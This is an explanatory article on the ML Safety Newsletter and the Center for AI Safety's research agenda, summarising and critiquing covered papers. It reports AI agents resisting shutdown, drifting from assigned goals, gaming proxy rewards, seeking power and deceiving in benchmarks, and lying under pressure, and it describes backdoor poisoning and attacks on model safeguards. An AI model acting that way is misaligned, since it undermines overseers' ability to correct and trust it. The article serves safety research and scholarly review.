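# The ML Safety Newsletter of Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

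## What the newsletter is and the research agenda behind it

The ML Safety Newsletter (MLSN) is a free email digest of technical research on making machine learning systems safe. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns its behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A typical issue summarizes a few recent papers and links to others. Dan Hendrycks started MLSN in 2021, and it had 18 issues by June 2026. Reletter, a directory of email newsletters, lists Hendrycks and Alice Blair as authors.

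In 2021 Hendrycks was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt advised him, according to a note on a research summary he published in 2023. Many of his papers up to then were about how image classifiers and language models behave on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs, so the newsletter partly covered his own specialty.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks now directs, describes itself in the podcast edition of its *AI Safety Newsletter* as a San Francisco nonprofit for research and field-building. Field-building means recruiting and equipping other researchers. CAIS lists computing power, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions under field-building in its *Work overview*.

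### The intended reader

Hendrycks opened MLSN #1, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, with "I am writing a monthly safety newsletter". He called it part of a larger community-building effort and said it would cover empirical safety research and "be palatable to the broader machine learning research community." By MLSN #7 the opening had become "CAIS is writing". The newsletter still used "palatable" in MLSN #8 but changed it to "accessible" in MLSN #9, where the same paragraph also referred readers to a new non-technical publication, the AI Safety Newsletter (AISN).

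MLSN #9 doesn't explain the change from "palatable" to "accessible", but the words suggest different worries. A writer tries to be palatable when readers may dislike the subject, and accessible when they may find it hard. In 2021 Hendrycks was plainly worried that readers might dislike the subject. MLSN #1 doesn't mention existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future.

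Because MLSN is written for ML researchers, who judge papers largely by their experiments, it mostly covers work with datasets and measured results. MLSN #9 acknowledged this limit when it shared a philosophy journal's call for papers, saying that the field needs conceptual and ethical work too. The newsletter also assumes a good deal of background knowledge. The first summary in MLSN #1 mentions a "vector-quantized encoder" without explaining it.

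CAIS did want MLSN readers to learn about existential risk eventually, though they did not have to accept the arguments about it first. In an early hiring notice for CAIS, Oliver Z described its mission as promoting "safety and x-risk" (existential risk) in the ML community and expressed the hope that most ML researchers would come to know the arguments.

### The agenda and its four areas

MLSN sorts papers under the headings of a research agenda published less than a month before the first issue. The agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), defines ML safety research as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. Hendrycks and Steinhardt wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. They concentrated on problems that growing capability would make worse or that seemed likely to get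 harder within the decade for other reasons.

They base their case for starting early partly on older kinds of engineering. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that places about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They add that expert review is no substitute for time, since Kempe's proof of the four color theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw. They also don't expect commercial competition to produce safe systems, and cite Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Methods for checking ordinary software also work poorly on trained networks, because a network consists of numbers that nobody wrote and that a short patch cannot correct.

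The agenda has four parts, and each contains several research problems.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under attack or in unusual conditions. Much of the research that existed in 2021 studied a single kind of attack, in which the adversary may change an input x to x + δ only if ‖δ‖ₚ, a standard measure of the change's size, is at most a small limit ε. In a picture, such a change can be too slight to notice. Real attackers face no such limit. A malware writer only needs to get past the detector, and the file need not resemble any harmless program. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask for defenses against attacks that people can see, and against attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

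Monitoring means detecting misuse, errors and unexpected behavior. It includes flagging anomalous inputs and improving calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches its record. When a calibrated system predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Monitoring also includes detecting backdoors. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into training data that developers scrape from the web, and the resulting system behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition lock that opens for an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewelry. They propose that some researchers plant backdoors while others try to find them, since testing a detector on only one kind of backdoor shows little about whether it would catch others.

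Alignment means getting a system to represent and pursue the goals people intend. Goals such as wellbeing are hard to measure, so developers substitute a proxy, and a capable system may raise the proxy without serving the goal. In one boat-racing game, an AI player got a high score by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. This problem is connected to robustness. Suppose one neural network has learned to score outcomes and a second system searches for the outcome with the highest score. The search tends to find outcomes that the network scores too highly, just as an adversary looks for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The scoring network must therefore be robust to such errors before developers can safely optimize for its scores.

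The fourth area, called external safety in 2021, concerns the setting in which people use AI. An AI system runs on ordinary software, so an intruder who breaks into that software may take control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using ML to detect attacks in progress and to patch insecure code. They also propose forecasting tools for institutions that must make decisions in a crisis, an idea they call speculative.

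This last area was renamed between versions of the paper. In the third version, Hendrycks and colleagues call it "External Safety" and describe it as "reducing deployment hazards". In a later version they call it "Systemic Safety" but keep the description. MLSN #1 uses the heading "External Safety", and by MLSN #7 the newsletter had switched to "Systemic Safety". The descriptions of two areas also changed in the abstract catalogued as Hendrycks (2022), where the fourth area is about "reducing systemic hazards" and alignment, previously "steering ML systems", is about "reducing inherent model hazards".

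The new vocabulary matches a scheme from safety engineering that Hendrycks taught in an online course, which CAIS presented in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. The course breaks risk into factors:

Risk = vulnerability × exposure to the hazard × hazard

The last factor combines the hazard's probability and its severity. Robustness lowers a system's vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard that comes from the model itself. Systemic safety grew to include using ML to help parties cooperate, which Hendrycks and colleagues had mentioned in 2021 only as a topic that might emerge. The course has a lecture on it, alongside lectures on cyberdefense and decision making, and *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* gives much the same examples.

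### Safety gains that do not count

On its research page, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, CAIS commits not to pursue work that improves safety as a result of improving a model's general capabilities. Larger and better trained models make fewer mistakes of many kinds, including some dangerous ones, so if every such improvement counted as safety research, almost all AI research would qualify. CAIS wants its work to improve safety "differentially", that is, faster than it improves everything else a model can do.

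The reason is that capability brings its own hazards. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discusses how naive attempts to advance safety can backfire and recommends improving the balance between safety and capabilities. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and advises researchers to watch for them in their own projects.

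The distinction between honesty and accuracy is an example of how the rule applies. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, and honest if it reports the beliefs it has. CAIS researchers built a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems) called MASK to measure the two separately. They found that larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. Accuracy thus improves with ordinary progress, so by CAIS's standard a project that raises it would not count as safety research, while one that raises honesty would.

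Other cases are less clear. The forum user zeshen, an engineer in the oil and gas industry, took the CAIS course soon after its release and reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. Making an image classifier robust to adversarial inputs seemed to zeshen no different from making it a better classifier. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, replied in comments within the review that the two are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. He conceded that anomaly detection is somewhat more correlated with general capability.

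Woodside's answer is good as far as measured accuracy goes. It makes membership of the field an empirical question, and the answer could change with a later generation of models. But it does not address a commercial effect. Unreliability keeps many products off the market, so a method that makes systems dependable may speed up their adoption even if it adds nothing to their general ability. CAIS's rule does not cover that effect because it concerns only a model's abilities.

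### The dispute over the framing

In October 2021, Hendrycks explained his strategy to readers already worried about advanced AI in issue #167 of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021) is the audio edition of that issue. Hendrycks supplied both the summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and the opinion that follows it, so the issue contains the case for the agenda but no outside review of it.

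Hendrycks thought the problems needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety. He did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as versatile as an educated adult, would attract that many people. He wrote that research concerning only AGI is "a nonstarter" for most academics. He wanted to win them over with interesting problems and prestige for solving them, rather than with "alignment philosophy arguments". The paper therefore avoids the term AGI, and either leaves existential risk implicit or refers to "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks also argued that researchers who will not act on existing risks will be even harder to interest in unprecedented ones.

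CAIS repeated the point when it announced the course. It said that most teaching material on AI safety assumes readers are more open than usual to the idea of existential risk, and that people trying to recruit ML researchers to the field cannot assume this.

Hendrycks then explained to Shah's readers the connections that the paper had only hinted at. Backdoors matter because they resemble a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can gain from behaving badly. Anomaly detectors could catch deceptive AI systems and engineered microorganisms. Insecure software could let powerful models spread to anyone who steals them, which he thought might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. A security researcher can work on any of these problems for ordinary reasons, without taking a position on extinction. But someone who reads only the paper learns little about how solving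 a given problem would prevent a catastrophe, and much of the criticism of the agenda concerns that gap.

Hendrycks reported that, before publication, well-informed reviewers often gave opposite advice, with some calling certain alignment problems unimportant and others calling the same problems the most critical. He and his coauthors therefore included most research directions.

Shah welcomed MLSN warmly. He wanted to know about these papers but lacked the time to read them all, and he often found them hard to put in context because he did not work in those areas. He endorsed the newsletter, and Hendrycks as a guide to the literature, without addressing whether the four areas cover the largest risks.

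The review by zeshen raises objections to the course. zeshen had no experience of working in ML and presented them partly as ways a student might misread the course, but several are hard to dismiss. One is that the areas are hard to tell apart. If a model's goals carry over reliably from training to use, zeshen asked, in what sense is it robust but not aligned? Woodside did not answer that question in his comments. The agenda paper gives the objection some support, since it classes as a robustness problem an assistant that competently books a flight to the wrong destination, which could as easily be called a failure of alignment.

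In the review, zeshen also questioned whether the course's techniques would scale to far more powerful systems. Many of them came from work on image classifiers, and zeshen doubted that rotating pictures during training would help align such a system. Woodside agreed about that technique but replied that such work can still give insight into what general robustness requires. This claim is modest and fair, but it leaves open how much of the insight transfers.

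The reply is stronger on cyberdefense. Protecting AI systems from hackers seemed to zeshen a different subject from giving them the right goals, but Woodside pointed out that a responsible developer's precautions do little good if someone steals the model and runs it irresponsibly. In this area at least, the path from the research problem to a catastrophe is short and plausible.

The review ends with requests for a clearer statement of the problem and a ranking of the most pressing issues. Part of that ranking already existed. Hendrycks had told Shah's readers that an appendix to the agenda paper rates problems by importance, tractability and neglect. Woodside said the course's material on existential risk was still incomplete.

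Hendrycks has since claimed, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as Dan H, that events favored his choices. He argued that topics from AI security, such as backdoors and adversarial robustness, have a very good record of relevance to existential risk, and a better one than subjects popular among researchers motivated by AGI, such as decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's goals from their behavior). His explanation is that security research is largely about extreme reliability, which models don't acquire automatically as they get larger, whereas they do pick up a commonsense grasp of what people like. This explanation is more persuasive than the comparison itself, because Hendrycks chose the topics on both sides and judged their records himself.

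## The issues of 2021 to 2023

MLSN #1 is a roundup of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Robustness, monitoring and alignment each have one featured paper with a short summary, followed by two to four more papers with a line each. External safety has only two one-line links, one to an analysis of security holes in code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and one to an ML system for making better decisions. The issue closes with a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation.

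Authors can still revise a submission, so Hendrycks may have worked from earlier versions of the papers than the ones available now. Differences between his summaries and the papers are therefore not necessarily his mistakes.

### The three featured papers of MLSN #1

The robustness paper is about Vision Transformers, image classifiers that split a picture into patches and process them roughly as a language model processes words. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Such a classifier may recognize a photograph of a cat but not a drawing of one.

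Their remedy changes only the input. An encoder turns each patch x into a list of numbers z(x) and looks for the closest entry in a codebook V₁, …, V_K, which has 1,024 entries in the ImageNet experiments:

k = argminⱼ ‖z(x) − Vⱼ‖₂

The classifier then receives the codebook entry Vₖ, called a discrete token, in addition to the usual pixel information. The term for this in MLSN #1 is a "vector-quantized encoder". A slight change to the patch usually doesn't change which entry is closest. Because each token carries little detail, the classifier has to rely more on how the tokens are arranged.

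Hendrycks reported that accuracy on ImageNet-Rendition, a set of cartoons, origami, toys and the like, rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. In the final version of the paper the figures (in percent) are these:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Rendition |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid ViT-B | 74.94 | 33.03 |
| ViT-B | 78.73 | 38.15 |
| ViT-B with discrete tokens and pixels | 79.48 | 44.77 |
| ViT-B with discrete tokens only | 78.67 | 48.82 |

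ViT-B is the "base" size of Vision Transformer. The hybrid is a different design that takes its input from an older kind of network, so the fair comparison is with the plain ViT-B, which makes the gain 6.6 percentage points instead of 11.8. The gain falls to 3.4 points for models that first train on a much larger image collection. The method still works, and its results on this test are best when it leaves out the pixels.

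MLSN #1 calls it "unclear" why the method works so well, but Mao and colleagues have evidence for their explanation. They tested classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People go by shape 96% of the time, the plain ViT-B 42%, and the ViT-B with discrete tokens 62%. When the researchers removed the information about where each patch belongs, the plain model lost 2.8% of its ImageNet accuracy and the new one lost 29%, so the new model depends far more on how the patches are arranged.

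The monitoring paper is *TruthfulQA*. Hendrycks's summary presents it as a case of misalignment, so it could also have gone under alignment. This means zeshen's later complaint that the areas are hard to tell apart already applies to the first issue. A language model learns to predict human writing, so if people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts well will tend to repeat the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this an imitative falsehood. They expected larger models to produce more of these falsehoods because larger models imitate better.

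TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and dropped the questions it reliably answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualified. The best model, a version of GPT-3 instructed to be careful about myths, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A human participant who answered 250 of them was truthful on 94%.

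According to MLSN #1, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did 17% worse than one with 0.125 billion. The paper gives this figure in percentage points. The share of true answers fell from 43.6% for the smaller model to 26.8% for GPT-J, a relative drop of more than a third.

The newsletter doesn't mention that the small model earned much of its score by giving uninformative answers. Lin and colleagues judged 54.3% of its answers informative, against 90.0% for GPT-J. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. If only answers that are both true and informative count, the order reverses, and GPT-J leads the small model by 18.2% to 10.3%.

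Evasiveness does not explain the whole effect. In a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot dodge the question, GPT-J was 12% less truthful than the small model. Lin and colleagues also changed a word or two in each question to remove the misconception. For example, GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was changed to ask about mops, it answered that they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better on the altered questions, as they do on most tests.

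The downward trend did not last. In an appendix on models released after the benchmark, Lin and colleagues report that the largest models in three newer families were more truthful than the smaller ones. Developers had trained one family on human preferences and another on more carefully filtered text. Anthropic had trained the third to behave as if it had been prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and without that step its models became less truthful with size. The Anthropic result fits Hendrycks's warning that "simply training more capable models may make the problem worse". Improvement with size was also slow. A straight-line extrapolation predicts that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice.

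Unlike MASK, TruthfulQA does not measure honesty separately from accuracy, so better scores on it do not show that models became more honest. Other researchers have since worked on honesty directly. For example, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which the newsletter covers, describes training GPT-5 to confess when it has broken its rules.

In the alignment paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents that game a proxy, like the AI player in the boat race. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a numerical reward. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks and measured how the agents did on the true reward as their networks grew.

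In one task, the agent controls cars that must merge onto a busy highway. The real goal is short commutes, and the proxy is high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

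For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. MLSN #1 leaves out these transitions, although they are probably the paper's most worrying result, because a developer who extrapolates from smaller models would get no warning. Checking that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated would not help much either, since they were in most of the cases where agents gamed the proxy.

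Hendrycks wrote that proxy gaming occurred in all four tasks: traffic, a COVID simulator, the Atari game Riverraid and blood glucose control. The evidence for the last two is weaker than this suggests. In Riverraid, neither proxy led to a drop in true reward as networks grew. Some gaming still occurred, since longer training on one proxy eventually hurt the true reward, and some agents exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. In the glucose task, larger agents lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin to do it. This counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues defined the true goal as the expected cost to a patient with little money.

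MLSN #1 also makes the countermeasure sound more finished than it was. Hendrycks wrote that the researchers "use anomaly detection" to mitigate proxy gaming, but they offer a benchmark for future detectors. Each detector receives one trusted agent and must flag the bad agents in a group of others. The researchers scored a few simple detectors by how often each would rank a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector in their main results scored below 60% on at least one of the five versions of the task. They add that an agent in training could learn to fool a detector, so detectors would need to withstand attack.

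### From images to language

The next two issues are mostly about images. In MLSN #2, one featured paper improves the training of Vision Transformers. Another finds that artificial pictures of what activates part of an image network help people understand it only slightly, and that ordinary photographs do about as well. MLSN #3 compares Vision Transformers with older networks, describes a method that mixes fractals into training pictures, and presents a collection of over 700,000 images of unfamiliar species for testing anomaly detectors. MLSN #2, #3 and #4 have no section on external safety.

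MLSN #4 covers a wider mix of topics. It features a paper in which GPT-3 answers questions and outputs its confidence in words, and it links to many papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Unlike the earlier issues, MLSN #5 covers only prizes and competitions. One offered $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, the kind of trend that TruthfulQA had shown.

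The fourth area, by then renamed systemic safety, got its first featured paper in MLSN #6. The paper introduces Autocast, a benchmark that tests how well models forecast world events using dated news articles. The first models got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for human experts and 50% for guessing. The issue also covers the risk of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction, which MLSN #1 had left out. It reports a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of that risk was 5%.

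MLSN #6 also criticizes a featured paper at unusual length. The paper argues that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, and that this "goal misgeneralization" is more dangerous than ordinary incompetence because the agent pursues the wrong goal skillfully. The newsletter expresses doubt that this distinction will last. Today's agents get stuck or behave randomly when something goes wrong. Future agents will probably recover and carry on, so a simple recognition error could lead a competent agent to pursue the wrong thing. The newsletter gives the example of Einstein, who called his involvement in the Manhattan Project his greatest mistake. He may have had the wrong goal, or he may have misjudged the consequences of a good one. If the distinction doesn't hold, research on goal misgeneralization may mainly make models more capable, which CAIS does not count as safety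 work.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a model is misaligned if it "knew" that its designers would not want the action. The reader conceded that this test mostly doesn't work for current models. It would also require a way to find out what a model knows.

MLSN #7 leads with a method that searches for a direction in a language model's activations along which a statement and its negation come out as opposites, one true and one false. The method needs no labeled examples of truth. On average it was 4% more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggests that the model encodes more about what is true than its output reflects. The newsletter warns that the method might pick up something other than the model's knowledge, and that advanced models might adapt to it.

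Two other papers in MLSN #7 analyze how small networks work. One shows how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if concepts that seldom occur together share neurons. The other explains "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The researcher worked out the procedure that one such network used for modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that the network had been learning it gradually since well before the sudden improvement.

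MLSN #8 continues in this direction with a study of which parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, identify the right indirect object in a sentence. It also returns to the problem that Pan and colleagues had studied in traffic and video games, this time in language models. The researchers used one model's scores as the standard for good answers, trained other models to approximate those scores, and then optimized answers to score well on the approximations. With enough optimization, the approximate score improved without any improvement in the original model's score. The same happened when they only generated several answers and kept the one with the highest approximate score.

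The newsletter still covered some research on images in 2023. MLSN #10 opens with research on getting past the safeguards of chatbots and compares the problem with computer vision, where simple attacks still frequently fooled the most robust classifiers after a decade of work and several thousand papers. The same issue covers a new benchmark of unforeseen attacks on image classifiers. The best model had learned from a large and varied set of images, without any training against attacks, and reached 27.7% accuracy. This result poses a problem for CAIS's rule about safety gains, because it suggests that at least some robustness comes from ordinary progress.

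### MLSN #9

By MLSN #9, in 2023, nearly all the featured papers were about language models, and two were on systemic safety. The monitoring paper introduces the tuned lens, a way to read a model's prediction before the model finishes computing it.

A language model of the usual kind has a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the activations h it receives:

h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, a fixed matrix W converts the activations into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. An earlier method, the logit lens, applies W to the activations of a middle layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. It works reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its output makes no sense before layer 21, and on some other models its top prediction in most layers is often the input token. One reason is that layers represent information differently,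 and W fits only the last one.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a translation step for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, while the language model stays fixed. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the correct next token, training does not push the lens to learn things the model hasn't learned.

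They tested the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its predictions were consistently better than those of the logit lens and much less biased toward particular tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, two models from one family differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though one is about 75 times the size of the other.

MLSN #9 describes the method accurately but reports no results. It says that the lens gives some ability to tell which layers contribute most to the final output. That claim needs qualifying, because a prediction that the lens decodes at layer 10 may come partly from the translation step. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by erasing from the model's activations the features that mattered most to the lens, and found that these tended to matter a great deal to the model's output too. This suggests that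 the lens reads features the model uses, but it doesn't measure how much each layer contributes. The newsletter lists the work under monitoring but omits the finding most relevant to that heading, which is that the sequence of predictions from layer to layer can be used to detect prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input), often with near-perfect accuracy.

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of the tradeoff between reward and morality, had a predecessor, covered in MLSN #2. For that project, Hendrycks and his coauthors marked morally significant events in text adventure games and found that about 17% of the actions that earned a reward were immoral. A second model that screened the agent's choices made it less destructive. MACHIAVELLI uses millions of annotations to measure deception, betrayal, theft, harm to wellbeing and power-seeking. According to MLSN #9, agents trained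 to reach goals may come to deceive and seek power. An artificial conscience and prompts about ethics both reduced this behavior but left "ample room for improvement." The newsletter encourages researchers to look for agents that behave better without giving up reward, but it gives no figures for how much the countermeasures helped or how much they reduced reward, so readers cannot judge how severe the tradeoff is.

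The third case is a proposal for policing the training of large models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts from the observation that harmful and useful models are trained on the same hardware, so an inspector who visits a data center cannot tell which kind is being trained. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power plants or bombs, but treaties have still made inspection workable.

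Under the design, specialized AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the network in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and, with the developer, check that training according to the record would produce the snapshots. The developer would hand over hashes, which are short codes computed from the files, to keep the data and the model confidential. Governments would track chips from the factory onward.

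MLSN #9 explains the first two parts well but omits the tracking of chips, a significant gap because a developer with a secret stock of chips could pass every inspection. Shavit acknowledges other limits. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. The scheme cannot detect small training runs or stop anyone from copying a dangerous model once it exists, and it depends on the most advanced models continuing to need very large training runs. Shavit presents the scheme as a list of technical problems that, if solved, would make verification possible, and the newsletter likewise describes the paper as laying foundations.

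MLSN #10 returned to one of those problems, proving which data went into a training run. It featured a paper on protocols that let a developer do this, for instance to show that a model was not trained on copyrighted text. The paper's methods caught a wide variety of the cheating strategies described in earlier work.

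## The issues of 2025 and 2026

When MLSN resumed in 2025 after a gap, it no longer sorted papers under headings for the four areas, as MLSN #1 had. A typical issue covers about three pieces of research and leaves out the lists of one-line links. From MLSN #16 onward, each item opens with a one-sentence "TLDR" summary, and most end with a passage called "Why This Matters".

Alice Blair, Hendrycks's co-author, seems to have done much of the writing in this period. Blair's LessWrong profile reads "I write the ML Safety Newsletter". Blair posted MLSN #19 there on March 12, 2026, and at least two more issues followed, so Reletter's count of 18 issues is out of date.

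### Sorting the items

Most of the research in MLSN #15 to #18 still has a place in the agenda of 2021:

| Issue | Subject | Nearest area |
|---|---|---|
| #15 | Harm done by agents that use computers | Robustness and alignment |
| #15 | Drifting goals and resistance to shutdown | Alignment |
| #15 | Criticism of research on scheming | None |
| #16 | Forecasting world events | Systemic safety |
| #16 | Filtering training data | Robustness, loosely |
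| #16 | Attacks on agents | Robustness |
| #17 | Measures of general ability | None |
| #17 | Mitigating deception | Alignment |
| #18 | Attacks on models' safeguards | Robustness |
| #18 | Activation oracles | Monitoring |
| #18 | Broad effects of narrow training | Alignment and monitoring |

The attack research in #16 and #18 shows in general that the safeguards of leading models still fail against determined attackers.

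OS-Harm, a benchmark in MLSN #15, tests both the robustness and the alignment of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and at Carnegie Mellon University built it. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, such as help with fraud. Others test robustness by placing a prompt injection in an email or web page. The benchmark also tests alignment by checking whether agents pursue goals that nobody gave them. Each agent gets a score for completing the task as well as for avoiding harm, because an agent too weak to do anything would otherwise look safe. Leading agents often did harm even on these short tasks, according to MLSN #15, which gives no rates.

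Two other studies in the issue concern corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Researchers with Apollo Research and the training program MATS told agents in a simulated stock market to build a portfolio with low carbon emissions. Agents that had earlier received a different goal, such as making money, sometimes only partly adopted the new one, and pressure from shareholders could also lead agents to deviate from the developers' instructions. Palisade Research told agents in the middle of a dull task that their computer would shut down and that they must comply. Most of the agents tried to cancel the shutdown in at least some trials. CAIS concludes that models that fail in these ways are "often difficult to correct or shut down", but it describes the frequency of the failures only as "a non-negligible number of trials".

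That looseness matters because the issue's last item discusses criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, objected that some studies rely on anecdotes from unrealistic settings, lack control conditions, and confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do. It also objected to exaggeration, including by secondary sources, and MLSN is a secondary source. CAIS replies that describing a model as thinking or interpreting is often clearer than a purely mechanical account, and recommends marking such language as informal. It also says some of the institute's arguments are unfair to a field that has to move quickly, but doesn't specify which ones.

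### Forecasts and filtered data

MLSN #16 first covers Prophet Arena, which comes from the SIGMA lab at the University of Chicago and the prediction market company Kalshi. People on Kalshi bet on questions about politics, technology, finance and popular culture, and the price of a bet works as a probability. Prophet Arena gives the same open questions to language models, which can search the news, and measures their calibration and the profit their forecasts would earn.

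The events in the benchmark have not happened yet, so no model can have memorized the answers. But a developer could still tune a model to the kinds of questions Kalshi tends to ask, so CAIS's claim that it is "impossible to overfit" on the benchmark is too strong.

According to the summary line, leading models forecast "with accuracy similar to prediction markets". The text below it reports that most models beat the average human forecaster on Kalshi in both calibration and profit, and that all of them do worse than the best humans. These results are compatible with the summary line but don't establish it. A market price combines many people's bets and is usually more accurate than a typical bettor, so a model can beat the average bettor and still be less accurate than the market. Bettors also win their money from one another and pay fees, so the average bettor loses a little, and a model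 could do better than that without making a profit. Good calibration isn't enough to show accuracy either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Supporting the claim would require comparing the models' probabilities with market prices on the same questions, which the text does not do.

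The best human forecasters are also the relevant standard for CAIS's argument. CAIS values AI forecasting because expert forecasters already help some organizations avert dangerous events, and AI could cover many more questions than experts can. The leaderboard is live, so the standings may have changed.

The same issue covers two projects, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Anthropic, that remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text first and then train it to refuse harmful requests. If the model's parameters are public, anyone can undo the refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of terms to pick out suspect documents and then a classifier to decide which to drop.

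Both teams measured the effect with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge much better than unfiltered ones, and they kept their average score on four general benchmarks. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. The result may not hold for larger models, which might be able to infer some of the removed material from what remains. CAIS calls the results preliminary and mentions the model's size in the text, but its summary line says without qualification that simple filters work "while maintaining performance". It does state clearly that filtering does not stop an attacker who supplies the missing material while using the model. It also reports that models were more robust when developers combined filtering with later safety training.

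### Two measures of general ability

MLSN #17, posted to LessWrong on November 19, 2025, reports that leading AIs score 57% "on tests for general intelligence" and can do 2.5% of remote freelance-type work.

The 57% is the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose first author is Hendrycks. GPT-4 scored 27%. The paper takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides intelligence into ten abilities, following an established theory in psychology. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so the total can hide a complete failure in one of them. GPT-5 got almost nothing for storing new long-term memories, and a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% even if it forgot everything between conversations.

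The second figure comes from Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The headline measure, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines it, is:

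Automation rate = projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's / all projects

The best agent achieved 2.5%. This does not contradict the 57%, because the index gives no credit for nearly acceptable projects. An agent that does each step acceptably 90% of the time would complete only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of projects with 20 independent steps. A modest gain in reliability can therefore raise the automation rate quickly.

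The rate did rise quickly, from the 2.5% reported in MLSN #17 to about 16% in the eight months to July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. But The Decoder judged that none of the three sample results from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, would pass as finished work.

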